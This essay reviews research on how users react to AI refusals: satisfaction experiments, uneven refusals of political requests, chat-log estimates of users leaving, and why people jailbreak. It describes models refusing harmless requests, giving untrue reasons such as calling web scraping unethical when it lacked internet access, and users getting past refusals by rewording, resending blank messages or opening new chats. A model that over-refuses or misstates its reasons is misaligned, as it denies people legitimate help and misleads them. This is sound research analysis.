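*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, by Nahar, Lee and colleagues, examines users' opinions of a whole system. In February 2026, 599 people in the United States each saw 18 everyday questions, such as what happens if you swallow gum, with replies that seemed to come from a live chatbot. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the replies in advance. Some were true, some were hallucinations (false answers that sound plausible), and some were refusals that read "I'm unable to answer that question." Participants did not know that the researchers had planted false answers.

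One group saw no refusals, two groups saw two refusals each, and two groups saw four each. Two of the four groups with refusals also saw a reason for each one, either that the model couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. In every group, half of the remaining answers were true and half were false. The scores below are on a scale from 1 to 5, and the last column gives the estimate for a person with an average liking for definite answers.

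| Group | Satisfaction with true answers | With false answers | With refusals | Overall opinion of the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | none shown | 3.35 |
| Two, no reason given | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.30 |
| Two, with reasons | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.32 |
| Four, no reason given | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 3.21 |
| Four, with reasons | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 3.22 |

Participants liked false answers much better than refusals, even though they had some idea which answers were false. They rated the accuracy of true answers at about 3.9 and of false ones at about 3.1. Since 3.1 is just above the middle of the scale, many people must have thought that a false answer might be right. That makes their preference easier to understand, because a doubtful answer can seem more useful than none.

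Giving a reason raised participants' satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 when they saw two refusals, but only from 1.24 to 1.41 when they saw four. The smaller rise could be due to chance. Nahar and colleagues conclude that explanations can't make up for frequent refusals. Repetition might instead explain the smaller rise, because participants who saw four refusals read each of the two stock reasons twice.

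After the last question, participants rated the system on 12 adjectives, including "likable", "competent", "trustworthy" and "useful", and said whether they intended to use it in future. The 13 ratings were so strongly correlated that the researchers averaged them into one score, so the experiment can't show whether refusals affect perceived competence differently from trust or intended use.

On that overall score, the system that never refused scored only 0.09 points higher than the average of the refusing systems, with a plausible range from 0.10 points lower to 0.28 points higher. Refusals may slightly lower users' overall opinion of a system, but a large drop is unlikely, at least in a setting like this. Refusals did lower average satisfaction across the 18 replies, from 3.38 with no refusals to 3.21 with two explained ones. That drop came entirely from the low ratings of the two refusals,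 as participants rated the other 16 replies about the same as the no-refusal group did.

The result is more striking because these systems refused 11% or 22% of harmless questions, far more than current models do in developers' tests. However, the session lasted only about 17 minutes, and participants didn't need the answers. The false answers may also have hidden an effect of the refusals, because people have little trust in a chatbot that is wrong half the time. Two or four refusals might reduce trust more in an assistant that people had found reliable.

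### Who thinks less of a refusing model

Participants differed in a way the averages don't show. Nahar and colleagues also measured need for cognitive closure, a person's desire for definite answers and dislike of ambiguity. Participants rated how well six statements described them, such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain."

People whose need for closure was one standard deviation above average gave the system that never refused an overall score 0.41 points higher than the refusing systems. Those one standard deviation below average scored it 0.24 points lower than the refusing systems, though this difference could be due to chance. Surprisingly, people with a high need for closure were no more dissatisfied with individual refusals than others, rating them about 1.9 points below answers, but they seem to have judged the system more harshly for them.

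People with a high need for closure were also somewhat worse at telling true answers from false ones. Their accuracy ratings for true and false answers differed by 0.72 points, compared with 0.93 for people with a low need for closure. The users who most prefer a model that always answers may therefore be the most easily misled by its mistakes.

The claim that refusals drive people to uncensored models requires only a minority of users to leave, so it could be true even if the average across users does not change. But someone who wants definite answers to factual questions needs a model that can answer them correctly, and an uncensored model is not necessarily better at that.

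### Whether refusals can raise trust

Some refusals may also make people trust a model more. People may find someone more believable after that person admits to not knowing something, and an occasional refusal could have the same effect. Nahar and colleagues cite evidence that gives this some support: advisers can seem more expert when their confidence varies between predictions.

Their own experiment found no such benefit. Participants did not rate a system's answers as more accurate, or think the system was more confident in them, when it had refused other questions. But the design gave them no good reason to, because half of the remaining answers were false in every group, so the refusing systems were no more reliable when they did answer. A real assistant that refused mainly when it was about to be wrong would be more accurate when it did answer, and users might notice this over weeks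 of use.

There is better evidence that refusals need not reduce trust. In earlier research that Nahar and colleagues describe, people judged systems that withheld uncertain predictions to be as competent and trustworthy as systems that always made a prediction. Explaining a refusal may also improve people's opinion of refusals in general. At the end of the 2026 experiment, participants rated statements such as "I see it as a sign of failure when AI systems refuse to answer." Those who had seen explained refusals were about a third of a point less negative than those who had seen unexplained ones.

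That survey's results for two other statements are ambiguous. The statement that refusing is more ethical than risking false information averaged 4.12 out of 5, and one about feeling reassured when an AI system acknowledges its limits averaged 3.72. The paper labels both items "reverse-coded" but doesn't make clear whether these averages come before or after the reversal, so they could mean that people agreed or that they disagreed.

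All the refusals in this experiment were for lack of knowledge. Participants asked nothing that could seem dangerous, and the researchers avoided divisive subjects such as politics and religion. "I'm unable to answer" indicates a limitation in the model, while a safety refusal usually implies that the model could answer but won't. A user might trust a model because of the first kind of refusal and still resent it for the second, so the experiment's reassuring result about overall opinion may not apply to safety refusals.

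The evidence that users approve of refusing dangerous requests comes mainly from judgements of single replies, such as the HH-RLHF raters' preference for refusals of violent or illegal requests. People may well trust a model more when they see it refuse someone else's dangerous request, but a preference for one reply doesn't establish that. That preference also does little to reassure a user whose own harmless request was refused.

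### Bias

A refusal looks biased only if the user believes the model would have answered a similar request about somebody else. Models do often treat such requests differently. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from six companies in March 2026, including one of Meta's. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, and Meta funds it through a trust.

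The Board's researchers asked each model for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. Five, including China and Saudi Arabia, actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five, including the United States and Japan, have no such laws or rarely enforce them. Models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of requests about the permissive ones. These figures count flyers and poems that praised the target or stayed neutral as refusals, because they did not fulfil the request.

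Many of these look like false refusals, because the researchers connected from Australia, where people may lawfully criticise foreign governments. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, refused to write a flyer against the King of Thailand and mentioned lèse-majesté laws, which make it a crime to insult royalty. A protester in Australia could reasonably wonder why Thai law applied to them.

Some users would not notice the uneven treatment. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer criticising Xi Jinping, and in one refusal it extended the restriction to "any other political leader". It wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump. Someone who asked only about Xi would see what looked like an even-handed rule. They would need to try another leader, or see someone else's comparison, to discover that the model did not follow it. The Oversight Board warns that the reasons models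 give are not reliable accounts of why they refuse. Explanations make refusals more satisfying, so an untrue explanation may still satisfy a user.

A user who did notice could still mistake a refusal to criticise Xi for sympathy with his government. When the models did say whether a government deserved support, they favoured permissive governments more often. When they advised against protesting in restrictive places, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive places. Some of the refusals may come from caution about the user's safety, but the Board could not determine the cause. Its results also varied with the type of request. For example, models refused 41% of requests for political opinions in both groups of places.

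Other studies have found different kinds of uneven refusal. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), 18 models refused 35.6% of questions about the negative aspects of Joe Biden's policies, compared with 16.9% for Donald Trump's. Trump's supporters had grounds for complaint, though developers have since replaced those models. Dai and colleagues found in 2025 that DeepSeek often refused questions on subjects that are sensitive in China, while OpenAI's systems did not.

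A model can also refuse often without being one-sided. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave models paired versions of questions about international conflicts and recorded how often they refused only one version. Two open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, refused outright at similar rates, 21% and 22%, but GPT-OSS refused only one version in 3.8% of cases, compared with 18% for Qwen. The paper suggests that some of the uneven treatment arises because models reject one version's scenario as implausible, rather than because they prefer a country, but it doesn't test this directly.

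These studies examined models and did not ask users whether a refusal made the model seem biased. Research on users' beliefs starts with perceived bias and studies its effects. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports a survey experiment on common misconceptions about economics. Some participants first read a warning that the model favoured the political party they opposed, while others read nothing about bias. As the title indicates, the model was less persuasive when people perceived it as biased.

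So believing a model is biased can make people less willing to accept what it tells them. But in that experiment, the researchers gave participants that belief. An experiment on refusals would need to show people a model that refuses requests about only one political side, then ask what they think of its politics.

Refusals may also make a model seem *less* biased. The Oversight Board notes that developers generally don't want their models to appear biased by offering political opinions, and some models decline to take sides about nearly every government. Users might see such a consistent policy as fair, but they may not enjoy it, since PRISM's participants gave lower ratings to models that declined to give an opinion.

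### Respect

Users who feel disrespected object to how the model treated them, whatever they think of its abilities or politics. The clearest evidence that refusals could make users feel this way is in their wording. Zappavigna studied how chatbots regulate moral values when they refuse requests, using linguistic methods for tracing judgements through a text. Part of that analysis concerns tenor, the relationship that a speaker's choice of words sets up with the listener.

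An apology implies that the chatbot has let the user down, but the moralising that Zappavigna found after it can imply that the user has done something wrong. Zappavigna analysed only the chatbots' words, so the study identifies a plausible cause of offence but doesn't show how many users are offended.

In Arena votes, safety refusals hurt a model's chance of winning more than technical refusals did. If users cared only about getting an answer, both kinds should hurt its chances about equally, since neither provides one. The difference may arise because some users feel judged by safety refusals or believe the model could have answered. It may also come from differences between the prompts that lead to each kind of refusal.

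Zheng and colleagues' experiment also fits the idea, because participants rated a direct refusal as less ethically appropriate when playing someone with a harmless purpose. But the researchers didn't ask them whether they felt respected.

A model can also slight users by ignoring their reasons. Li and colleagues cite 2026 research by Pattison and colleagues on "blind refusal", in which models refuse to help people get round a rule whether it is just, unjust or absurd. A tenant trying to get round a landlord's ban on overnight guests might receive the same reply as someone trying to cheat in an exam. The tenant could reasonably feel that the model had sided with the landlord without considering the tenant's reasons.

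A refusal matters more when a user has confided in the model. *Beyond the Single Turn* notes that people who turn to AI models for mental health support value them partly for being accessible. Someone who has spent an hour describing a crisis may experience a refusal as a rejection, even if the same sentence would seem routine at the start of a chat. Ratings of single replies would miss this experience because it depends on what came before. Interviews are a good way to learn about it, but they can't show how common it is.

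Developers may face a trade-off between making a model seem respectful and making it seem competent. Attributing a refusal to the model's limits avoids accusing the user but makes the model look less able. Earlier research summarised by Li and colleagues found that apologising and taking responsibility can affect people's trust in a system that has failed. Nahar and colleagues found that admitting inability did little harm to people's overall opinion. Developers might therefore be tempted to present safety refusals as inability, but that would be a false excuse, and a user who later saw the model answer a similar question would have good reason to doubt its other explanations.

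## What users do in the next turn after a refusal

A user's opinion of a model affects safety only if the user acts on it, and the first action researchers can observe is the user's next message. After a refusal, a user may ask again, argue, try to trick the model, change the subject or stop writing, and chat logs record which.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW* ("refusal aversion in the wild"), used such logs to estimate how often a refusal makes people stop writing. Here, re-engaging means sending another message after the model's reply. Among the 13 combinations of model and chat collection with fairly precise estimates, refusals clearly reduced re-engagement in seven, by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. In the other six, the effect could be zero.

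### Where the chats come from

The data come from two public collections of real conversations. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of chats from people who got free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting the researchers publish their conversations. Users needed no account, so researchers have to tell them apart by details such as scrambled IP addresses and browser information. The first million conversations came from 204,736 IP addresses, and about 59% of the conversations ended after a single reply. At least one of two automatic filters flagged over 10% of users' messages as toxic, and most of the toxic material was sexual.

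Kireyev used a later version, *WildChat-4.8M-Full*, which holds 4.7 million conversations. It includes the toxic chats that the ordinary public release leaves out, and those chats contain many of the refusals.

The other collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, contains a million conversations from the Vicuna demo and Chatbot Arena website. Kireyev used only the chats with a single model, so these users did not see another model's answer beside the refusal, whereas Arena voters often did. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* describes WildChat as closer to people's real needs and LMSYS as having more edge cases. Refusals made up around 2.5% of LMSYS replies in that study and under 1% of WildChat replies.

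### Why a simple comparison misleads

Kireyev's main estimate of a refusal's effect on whether users write again is only 3 percentage points. In a simple comparison of users of Koala-13b, an early open-weight chat model, the share who wrote again was 21 points lower after a refusal than after an answer.

The rest of the gap arises because refused users ask for different things than users who get answers. Someone who types an obscenity to see what happens is likely to be refused and to leave after any reply, while someone who asks for a war story will probably get it and come back for the next chapter. Comparing the two makes the refusal appear to cause a departure that would have happened anyway. Kireyev's figures imply that about 8% of Koala's refused users wrote again, and that only about 11% would have if Koala had answered them.

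The unadjusted comparison can also hide a drop in how many users write again. In one group of chats with GPT-4o-mini, refused users were 2 percentage points more likely to write again than users who got an answer. After adjustment, refused users were estimated to be about 5 points less likely to write again, though the true difference could be zero.

### A coin toss inside the model

A company could measure a refusal's effect directly by refusing some users at random. But it would have to answer the other users' risky prompts, including ones its policy forbids. Businesses that build products on another company's model usually can't adjust the model's refusals.

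Kireyev relies instead on the fact that language models choose their words partly by chance, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. For example, two conversations with the open model Vicuna-13b began with the same request for a violent speech by a gangster. The user left the conversation in which the model refused and continued the one in which it complied. If only chance decided which conversation got the refusal, the request can't explain why the user left one and not the other.

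To find many such cases, Kireyev had an AI judge label whether the first reply in each conversation was a refusal, including refusals for safety, policy or inability. A second program turned each opening prompt into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning. OpenAI's moderation tool gave each prompt a risk score, and Kireyev kept only those that scored above 0.01, a low threshold that still excludes most plainly benign requests.

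The outcome is whether the user sends another message after the model's first reply. Any message counts, including a complaint or a blank message.

One way to make the comparison is matching, which pairs each refused prompt with an answered one that has nearly the same meaning and risk score. Matching discards every prompt without a close partner. The main estimate therefore uses all the conversations and two sets of predictions, and it comes to this:

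$$\text{effect} = \frac{1}{R}\left[\sum_{\text{refused}} (Y_i - m_i) \; - \sum_{\text{answered}} \frac{e_i}{1-e_i}\,(Y_i - m_i)\right]$$

R is the number of refused conversations. Y is 1 if the user wrote again and 0 if not. The prediction m is the chance that a user who sends this prompt writes again after an answer, and e is the chance that the model refuses the prompt.

The first sum compares what users did after a refusal with predictions of what they would have done after an answer. The second sum corrects those predictions. If users who got an answer also wrote less than predicted, the predictions were too high, and the second sum removes that error. It gives more weight to answered prompts that the model was likely to refuse, because they most resemble the refused ones. Statisticians call this estimate doubly robust because, with enough data, it is accurate if either the predictions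 of what users do or the predictions of which prompts are refused are right.

The paper's main text prints a different formula, which would give the average effect over all risky prompts, including those the model almost never refuses. The worked example in the appendix uses the formula above, which gives the effect on the conversations the model refused. Kireyev reports that rerunning the calculation reproduced the published result exactly.

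### One prompt worked through

In the worked example, GPT-4-Turbo received the same request ten times. The request was for the synopsis of an episode, based on the Disney cartoon *Encanto*, in which one character hypnotises her cousin into acting like a dog. The model refused nine times and complied once. Kireyev works through the calculation for one of the refusals and for the single answer.

| | Refused | Answered |
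|---|---|---|
| Did the user write again? (Y) | No, 0 | No, 0 |
| Predicted chance of writing again after an answer (m) | 0.293 | 0.371 |
| Predicted chance of a refusal (e) | 0.559 | 0.497 |
| Contribution to the sum | −0.293 | +0.367 |

Neither user wrote again, so simple matching would find no difference between them. In the formula, the refused user is evidence that refusals make users less likely to write again, because that user had a predicted 29% chance of doing so if answered. The answered user is evidence against this, because that user had a predicted 37% chance of writing again and didn't, which suggests that the predictions are too high for prompts like this one.

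The two predictions differ, although the prompt is the same, because each comes from a program trained on data that excludes the conversation being predicted. They are also rough, putting the chance of refusal at about half when the model refused this prompt nine times in ten. The method depends on such errors averaging out. Adding up the contributions from all 36,410 conversations with this model and dividing by its 5,943 refusals gives a fall of 13.4 points.

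### How many people stop

The table gives all 13 estimates. WildChat appears as two samples, one of general traffic and one that Kireyev selected for risky prompts, but both analyses use only prompts above the 0.01 threshold. The second column is calculated from the effects and from figures in an appendix on labelling errors; the paper does not report it.

| Model and sample | Would have written again after an answer | Effect of refusal, in points | 95% interval |
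|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (risky) | 34% | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, November 2023 (risky) | 27% | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b (LMSYS) | 30% | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, January 2024 (risky) | 31% | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o (general) | 18% | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b (LMSYS) | 30% | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o (risky) | 10% | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
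| GPT-4o-mini (risky) | 14% | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b (LMSYS) | 11% | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini (general) | 3% | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini (risky) | under 3% | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b, base model (LMSYS) | 7% | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (risky) | 25% | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

Most users who were refused would have stopped writing even if the model had answered. Of every 100 people refused by the first GPT-4, about 66 would have left anyway, 17 left because of the refusal, and 17 wrote again, half as many as would have continued after an answer. Across the seven clear results, refusals reduced follow-up messages by 24% to 51%.

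Some of the unclear results provide little evidence on whether users mind refusals. Almost no GPT-4.1-mini users wrote again even after an answer, so refusals could hardly lower that rate. Koala's result is close to a clear drop in re-engagement, and matching on near-identical prompts increased the estimated drop from 3.1 to 10.6 points.

The effect shrank across the three versions of GPT-4, from 17.4 points to 13.4 and then 9.8. Later refusals may have been easier to accept. But the intervals overlap widely, and each version served different people in different months, so the decline could also be due to chance or to changes in who was using the site.

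After GPT-4o refused, re-engagement was 7.6 percentage points lower than expected in the general sample and 2.9 points lower in the risky one. Kireyev concludes that the effect of a refusal depends partly on the users, since the model, the website and most of the months were the same in both samples. That seems reasonable, but part of the difference is due to the risky sample's lower expected re-engagement. As a share of expected follow-ups, the drops were 42% and 29%, which are proportionally closer.

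The method works worst on the models that refuse most. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of its risky prompts, which left little chance variation in whether it refused, so Kireyev did not include it among the 13 models.

### How far to trust the estimates

The coin-toss argument fails if something that the embedding and risk score miss affects both whether the model refuses and what the user does next. A prompt might contain a jailbreak phrase that makes the model more likely to refuse and that only persistent users would type. Kireyev calculated that, for six of the 13 estimates, such a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of refusal to overturn the matched comparison. The other seven estimates are less secure.

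Changes over time seem to have little effect on the estimates. One version of GPT-4-Turbo refused 8.4% of its prompts in November 2023 and 25.4% in March 2024, but adjusting for the date changed the estimates for the three largest risky samples by at most 0.13 points.

The refusal labels are a bigger concern, because the AI judge may label partial answers as refusals. When Kireyev used a different judge, six of the seven clear losses remained, although this check did not account for people who appear many times in the data. The exception was Vicuna-13b, whose loss shrank from 7.1 points to 1.8 and was no longer clear. The second judge also classed 82% of GPT-4o-mini's supposed refusals in the general sample as answers, so that estimate may have little to do with refusals.

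The measured effect also combines the effect of refusing with that of the refusal's wording. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4-Turbo, the drop was 16.6 points after shorter refusals and 9.6 after longer ones. That difference could be due to chance, but it fits the Arena votes, in which longer safety refusals won more often.

All the prompts were in English, and the models date from 2023 to mid-2025. Both websites attracted enthusiasts and testers. WildChat's users also had no subscription to give up, so they may have ended their chats after a refusal more readily than paying customers would. Because the study required some moderation signal, it leaves out false refusals of completely bland requests. Kireyev warns against applying the numbers to consumer products and suggests that companies run the method on their own logs.

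The study also follows each conversation only as far as the third message, so it can't show whether anyone gave up on the assistant. *A Conversation Analysis of Non-Progress and Coping Strategies* (Li, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) examined three months of conversations between 1,685 users and a bank's chatbot of an older kind. Kireyev cites its finding that about 45% of long-term abandonments came after a single failure to make progress. This doesn't establish that one failure drives people away, because the figure doesn't include users who met a failure and stayed. People who try a service only once or twice also have little time to meet more than one failure.

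### What people write when they do write again

A user who sends a third message may not be content. Kireyev used an AI judge to sort all 3,046 third messages that followed a refusal and 2,000 that followed an answer. The table leaves out blank messages.

| Next message | After a refusal | After an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats, rephrases or refines the request | 58.3% | 82.8% |
| Jailbreak attempt or other escalation | 19.5% | 6.5% |
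| New topic | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Complaint without another try | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Thanks, goodbye or small talk | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Other | 1.5% | 0.8% |

In the first row, the messages after an answer are ordinary follow-ups, such as asking for a longer version, while those after a refusal ask again for what the model wouldn't provide. Together with jailbreak attempts and other escalations, these repeated requests make up 78% of the written messages after a refusal. People who are unhappy with a refusal mostly try again or stop replying. Complaints make up 8% of the written messages, which may be one reason why *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found no link between refusals and negative feedback.

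Of the 13 models, only GPT-3.5 had users who seemed more likely to write again after a refusal, by 8.2 points. Kireyev attributes this to unusually persistent users. In this sample too, 78% of the written follow-ups retried or escalated the request. Jailbreak-style tactics appeared in 17.3% of these follow-ups, compared with 4.6% of those written after the model had complied.

This sample is unusual because 41% of all messages after a refusal were blank. The share was at most 5.5% for every model except GPT-3.5. Sending a blank message made GPT-3.5 reply again, and in a spot check the new reply often contained what the model had just refused.

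These blank messages may account for the whole exception. The paper's figures imply that about 33% of GPT-3.5's refused users sent a third message. Excluding blank messages lowers that to about 19%, below the roughly 25% expected after an answer. This estimate is rough, because some people who sent a blank message would otherwise have typed something. But it suggests that GPT-3.5's users disliked refusals much as other models' users did, and had found an easy way round them.

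The positive estimate also depends on people who appear repeatedly in the data. It drops to 1.9 points when Kireyev compares only conversations from different internet addresses, and the interval then includes zero.

### Starting again in a new chat

Some users who seem to leave after a refusal have just opened another chat. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in WildChat by linking similar story requests across conversations. Models refused about 23% of the explicit story prompts (including those with sexual content or body humour) and 1.9% of the rest.

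After a refusal, a user's next sensitive prompt repeated the text of the earlier one within two hours 17% of the time, compared with 8% after other replies. About 36% of the repeats were not refused. Among users who retried both in a new chat and in the same one, repeats worked 28% of the time in a new chat and 7% in the same one. The difference is probably because the model's input in the same chat includes its earlier refusal, and its replies tend to stay consistent with it.

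Opening a new chat is therefore a sensible way to retry, but Kireyev's measure counts the old chat as abandoned even if the same person pastes the same prompt into a new one a minute later. One of the paper's matched pairs may be an example. Someone sent GPT-4-Turbo the same yes-or-no question about designing a wartime game twice in one month from the same address. The chat in which the model refused ended there, while the one in which it answered continued.

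In the three largest risky samples, both prompts came from the same address in 77% to 84% of the matched pairs. When Kireyev compared only prompts from different addresses, the loss remained for the two versions of GPT-4-Turbo, at 27.6 and 10.1 points, although the prompts in these pairs were less alike. Repeated use by the same people therefore doesn't explain the loss. But a refused user in one of these pairs could also have started a new chat, so the estimates probably overstate how many people gave up.

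It is hard to tell how much resending in new conversations reduces the losses in the table. Deshmukh and colleagues found that 94% of revised prompts had their closest earlier version in a different conversation, but they counted only rewrites of whole prompts, not short requests such as "make it about a cat" that people send within a chat. They also found that 17% of the prompts people sent after a refusal were resends, compared with 8% otherwise. These are shares of the prompts that people went on to send, so the difference can't simply be subtracted from the losses in the table.

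Kireyev argues that the estimates are, if anything, too low, because many users who stayed were pressing the refused request and were not satisfied. This is a fair point about satisfaction, but unseen retries bias the estimates upward as a measure of how many users leave.

Retrying can't work when the model is unable to do the task. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes a WildChat conversation in which the model refused to collect data from a website because doing so was "unethical and against the policies of OpenAI". In fact, it couldn't collect the data because it had no internet access. A user who believed the stated reason might keep explaining their good intentions to no effect.

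### Whether leaving is a bad outcome

Kireyev presents the method mainly as a way for companies to measure what they lose when users stop writing. Kireyev also says companies should weigh this loss against the benefit of refusing harmful requests. For everyone else, whether the end of a chat matters depends on what the user wanted and what they did next.

Users who leave after a refusal look the same in a log, whether the refusal helped, did harm or made little difference. If an angry man asks for a threatening note to his neighbour, is refused and goes to bed, the refusal has worked. If a student asks how a historical poison worked and gives up after a refusal, she has lost something useful and nobody is safer. If she finds the answer in an encyclopedia two minutes later, the refusal has done little harm or good.

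The loss may be more serious when someone is looking for support. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, people who had used AI models for their mental health described being refused and treated as a risk when they only wanted to talk. One had been discussing how alcohol affects people as they age, and the model told them to speak to a doctor. Participants reported feeling insulted and watched, and some wanted the model to ask what they meant before it refused. A person who stops writing after such a refusal may have nobody else to talk to, but the log would not show this.

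It is also not always good when users stay. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) describes how a chatbot that repeats the same refusal word for word can lead the user to escalate or stop, with the conversation getting nowhere. An escalating user would still raise the re-engagement rate. Kireyev also cites experiments by De Freitas and colleagues in which emotionally manipulative goodbyes from companion apps made users stay longer.

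Kireyev did not separate harmless requests from harmful ones, so we can't judge whether a refusal was worth the lost conversation. The 17% of users who left the first GPT-4 because of a refusal may include some who dropped a bad idea and others who only wanted a story.

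## Refusals as a motive for jailbreaking

Kireyev found that users try to jailbreak a model more often after a refusal than after an answer, but it is unclear how much over-refusal contributes to jailbreaking. People also jailbreak models out of curiosity, for fun, for attention, to study security or to get something harmful, and chat logs rarely show which motive a user had. In surveys and interviews, people mention curiosity and fun at least as often as wanting a particular answer. Those who did want an answer may have asked for something harmless or for something the provider meant to withhold, and most of the studies don't separate the two.

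### What ordinary users report

Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, asked ordinary users about their reasons for jailbreaking. They screened 3,270 UK adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. In June and July 2024 they surveyed 906 of them who used a chatbot at least once a week. They left the word "jailbreak" out of the questions because people may jailbreak without thinking of it that way. Instead, they asked participants whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused them and, if so, whether they had ever tried to make it produce what it had refused.

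The paper reports answers from 834 people on the first question. Of these, 351 (42%) had met a refusal, and 231 of the 351 had tried to get past one. That is about two-thirds, under a broad definition that includes people who politely explained what they meant and asked again as well as people who lied to the model.

Curiosity or fun was at least part of the reason for most of the 231. Participants could give several reasons, and 129 wanted to explore the chatbot's capabilities or boundaries, 121 did it for fun and 120 wanted the information. Since 65 people named two of these reasons and 38 named all three, the totals imply that about 126 named only one. The paper gives 191, which doesn't fit its other counts. Between 17 and 82 people wanted only the information, depending on which reasons people paired.

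Even the people who wanted information may not have been falsely refused. The survey had no question about what they had requested, so someone who wanted to understand a medicine's side effects and someone who wanted to poison a relative would have ticked the same box. It also had no box for mistaken refusals, though two people wrote in something close to that. One was writing a book with a gory scene, and the other said the chatbot had misread the request and "I was doing nothing wrong". Two is probably an undercount, because others with the same complaint may have ticked the information box.

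The survey probably also misses some determined jailbreakers, because only people who remembered a refusal answered the question about getting past one. That leaves out anyone who used a jailbreak from the start and never saw a refusal.

### What enthusiasts say

People who jailbreak as a hobby or a job give a fuller account of their motives. For *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 of them in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. The researchers first approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. The participants included research scientists, software engineers, an artist and an inventory worker at a cannabis farm.

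The researchers used grounded theory, which builds an explanation from interviews instead of testing one chosen in advance. They attached 265 tags to passages from nearly 27 hours of video, grouped the tags into categories and combined the categories into a single account. They judged 28 interviews enough because the later ones added little to the categories.

Their final list has five motives:

- **Curiosity** about what the models could do.
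- **Fun**, which was enough for most participants.
- **Concern** about harm. One participant wanted people to see that OpenAI did not have its models under control.
- **Professional reasons**, such as a job in security or the hope of getting one.
- **Social reasons**, such as credit from other enthusiasts or attention online.

Most participants attacked models mainly out of interest or enjoyment, in their own time. The final account does not list frustration with blocked requests as a motive, although it may have come up, because the early tags include "goal; getting around block" and "unwanted safety".

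This is weak evidence that over-refusal matters little to jailbreakers in general. Inie and colleagues chose people who shared their attacks publicly, and mostly set aside what those people said about ordinary uses of the models. A novelist who jailbroke a model to write a murder scene and told nobody would not have been in the sample. People with criminal aims would also be missing. The researchers included harmless intent in their definition of the activity, and the participants said they meant no harm, though the researchers acknowledged that nobody was likely to confess to a crime in an interview.

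The interviews show why a harmful request is poor evidence of a harmful purpose. Some participants described games in which the aim was to get a model to supply a drug recipe or ideas for crimes. A player may have no interest in the drugs and only want to get an answer the model is supposed to withhold. The creator of Jailbreak Chat, a website that collected jailbreaks, similarly compared a successful jailbreak to unlocking the next level of a video game (Fortune, 2023). Fixing false refusals would do little to discourage such players, since they choose requests that a model ought to refuse.

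Research is a separate motive. In interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), people who study red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) gave reasons such as filling technical gaps, responding to their organisations and making models safer. People were also testing and provoking chatbots before ChatGPT. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) classified 16.7% of an earlier chatbot's users as motivated by testing, 16.1% by trolling and 10.1% by adult content. Those were reasons for using the chatbot at all, so the percentages don't show how common each motive is among jailbreakers.

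The people who write jailbreaks may also have different motives from the people who use them. Visitors to Jailbreak Chat could try and rate jailbreaks that others had submitted, so someone with a blocked homework question could use a method that someone else had invented for fun. Inie and colleagues compare this to early iPhones, which owners jailbroke both to change the background image and to install pirated software. Restricting harmless changes gave owners a reason to learn a technique that they could also use for piracy.

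### How a false refusal could teach evasion

The same thing could happen with AI models. Suppose a gardener asks how to kill a tree stump, and the model refuses but then answers when she rewords the question. After this happens a few times, she may come to see refusals as obstacles rather than warnings. If she later wants something that the provider has good reason to withhold, she already has the habit of trying to get round the model, and some practice at it.

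Researchers have observed the first step on the path from refusal to jailbreaking, in which models refuse harmless requests. The reasons they give are sometimes false, as with the web-scraping request in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*. That study found refusals in 138 of 450 labelled conversations, although its method of selecting conversations made refusals more common than usual.

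Rewording a refused request sometimes gets an answer. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes a student who rephrased a refused question and got a usable outline, then a sample answer. The refusal added two turns to the conversation. Even resending a sensitive story prompt unchanged often works. Users could conclude from this that refusals are arbitrary, which is worse than concluding that their first wording was unclear.

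It is less certain whether users learn anything lasting. In the student chats, about 7% of the labelled turns were statements by ChatGPT about what it could not do. The paper argues that within a few encounters, students would know when to expect a refusal and roughly how ChatGPT would word it. But a student who can predict a refusal may not ask. After ChatGPT said it couldn't see the pages of a colouring book, one student insulted it and left.

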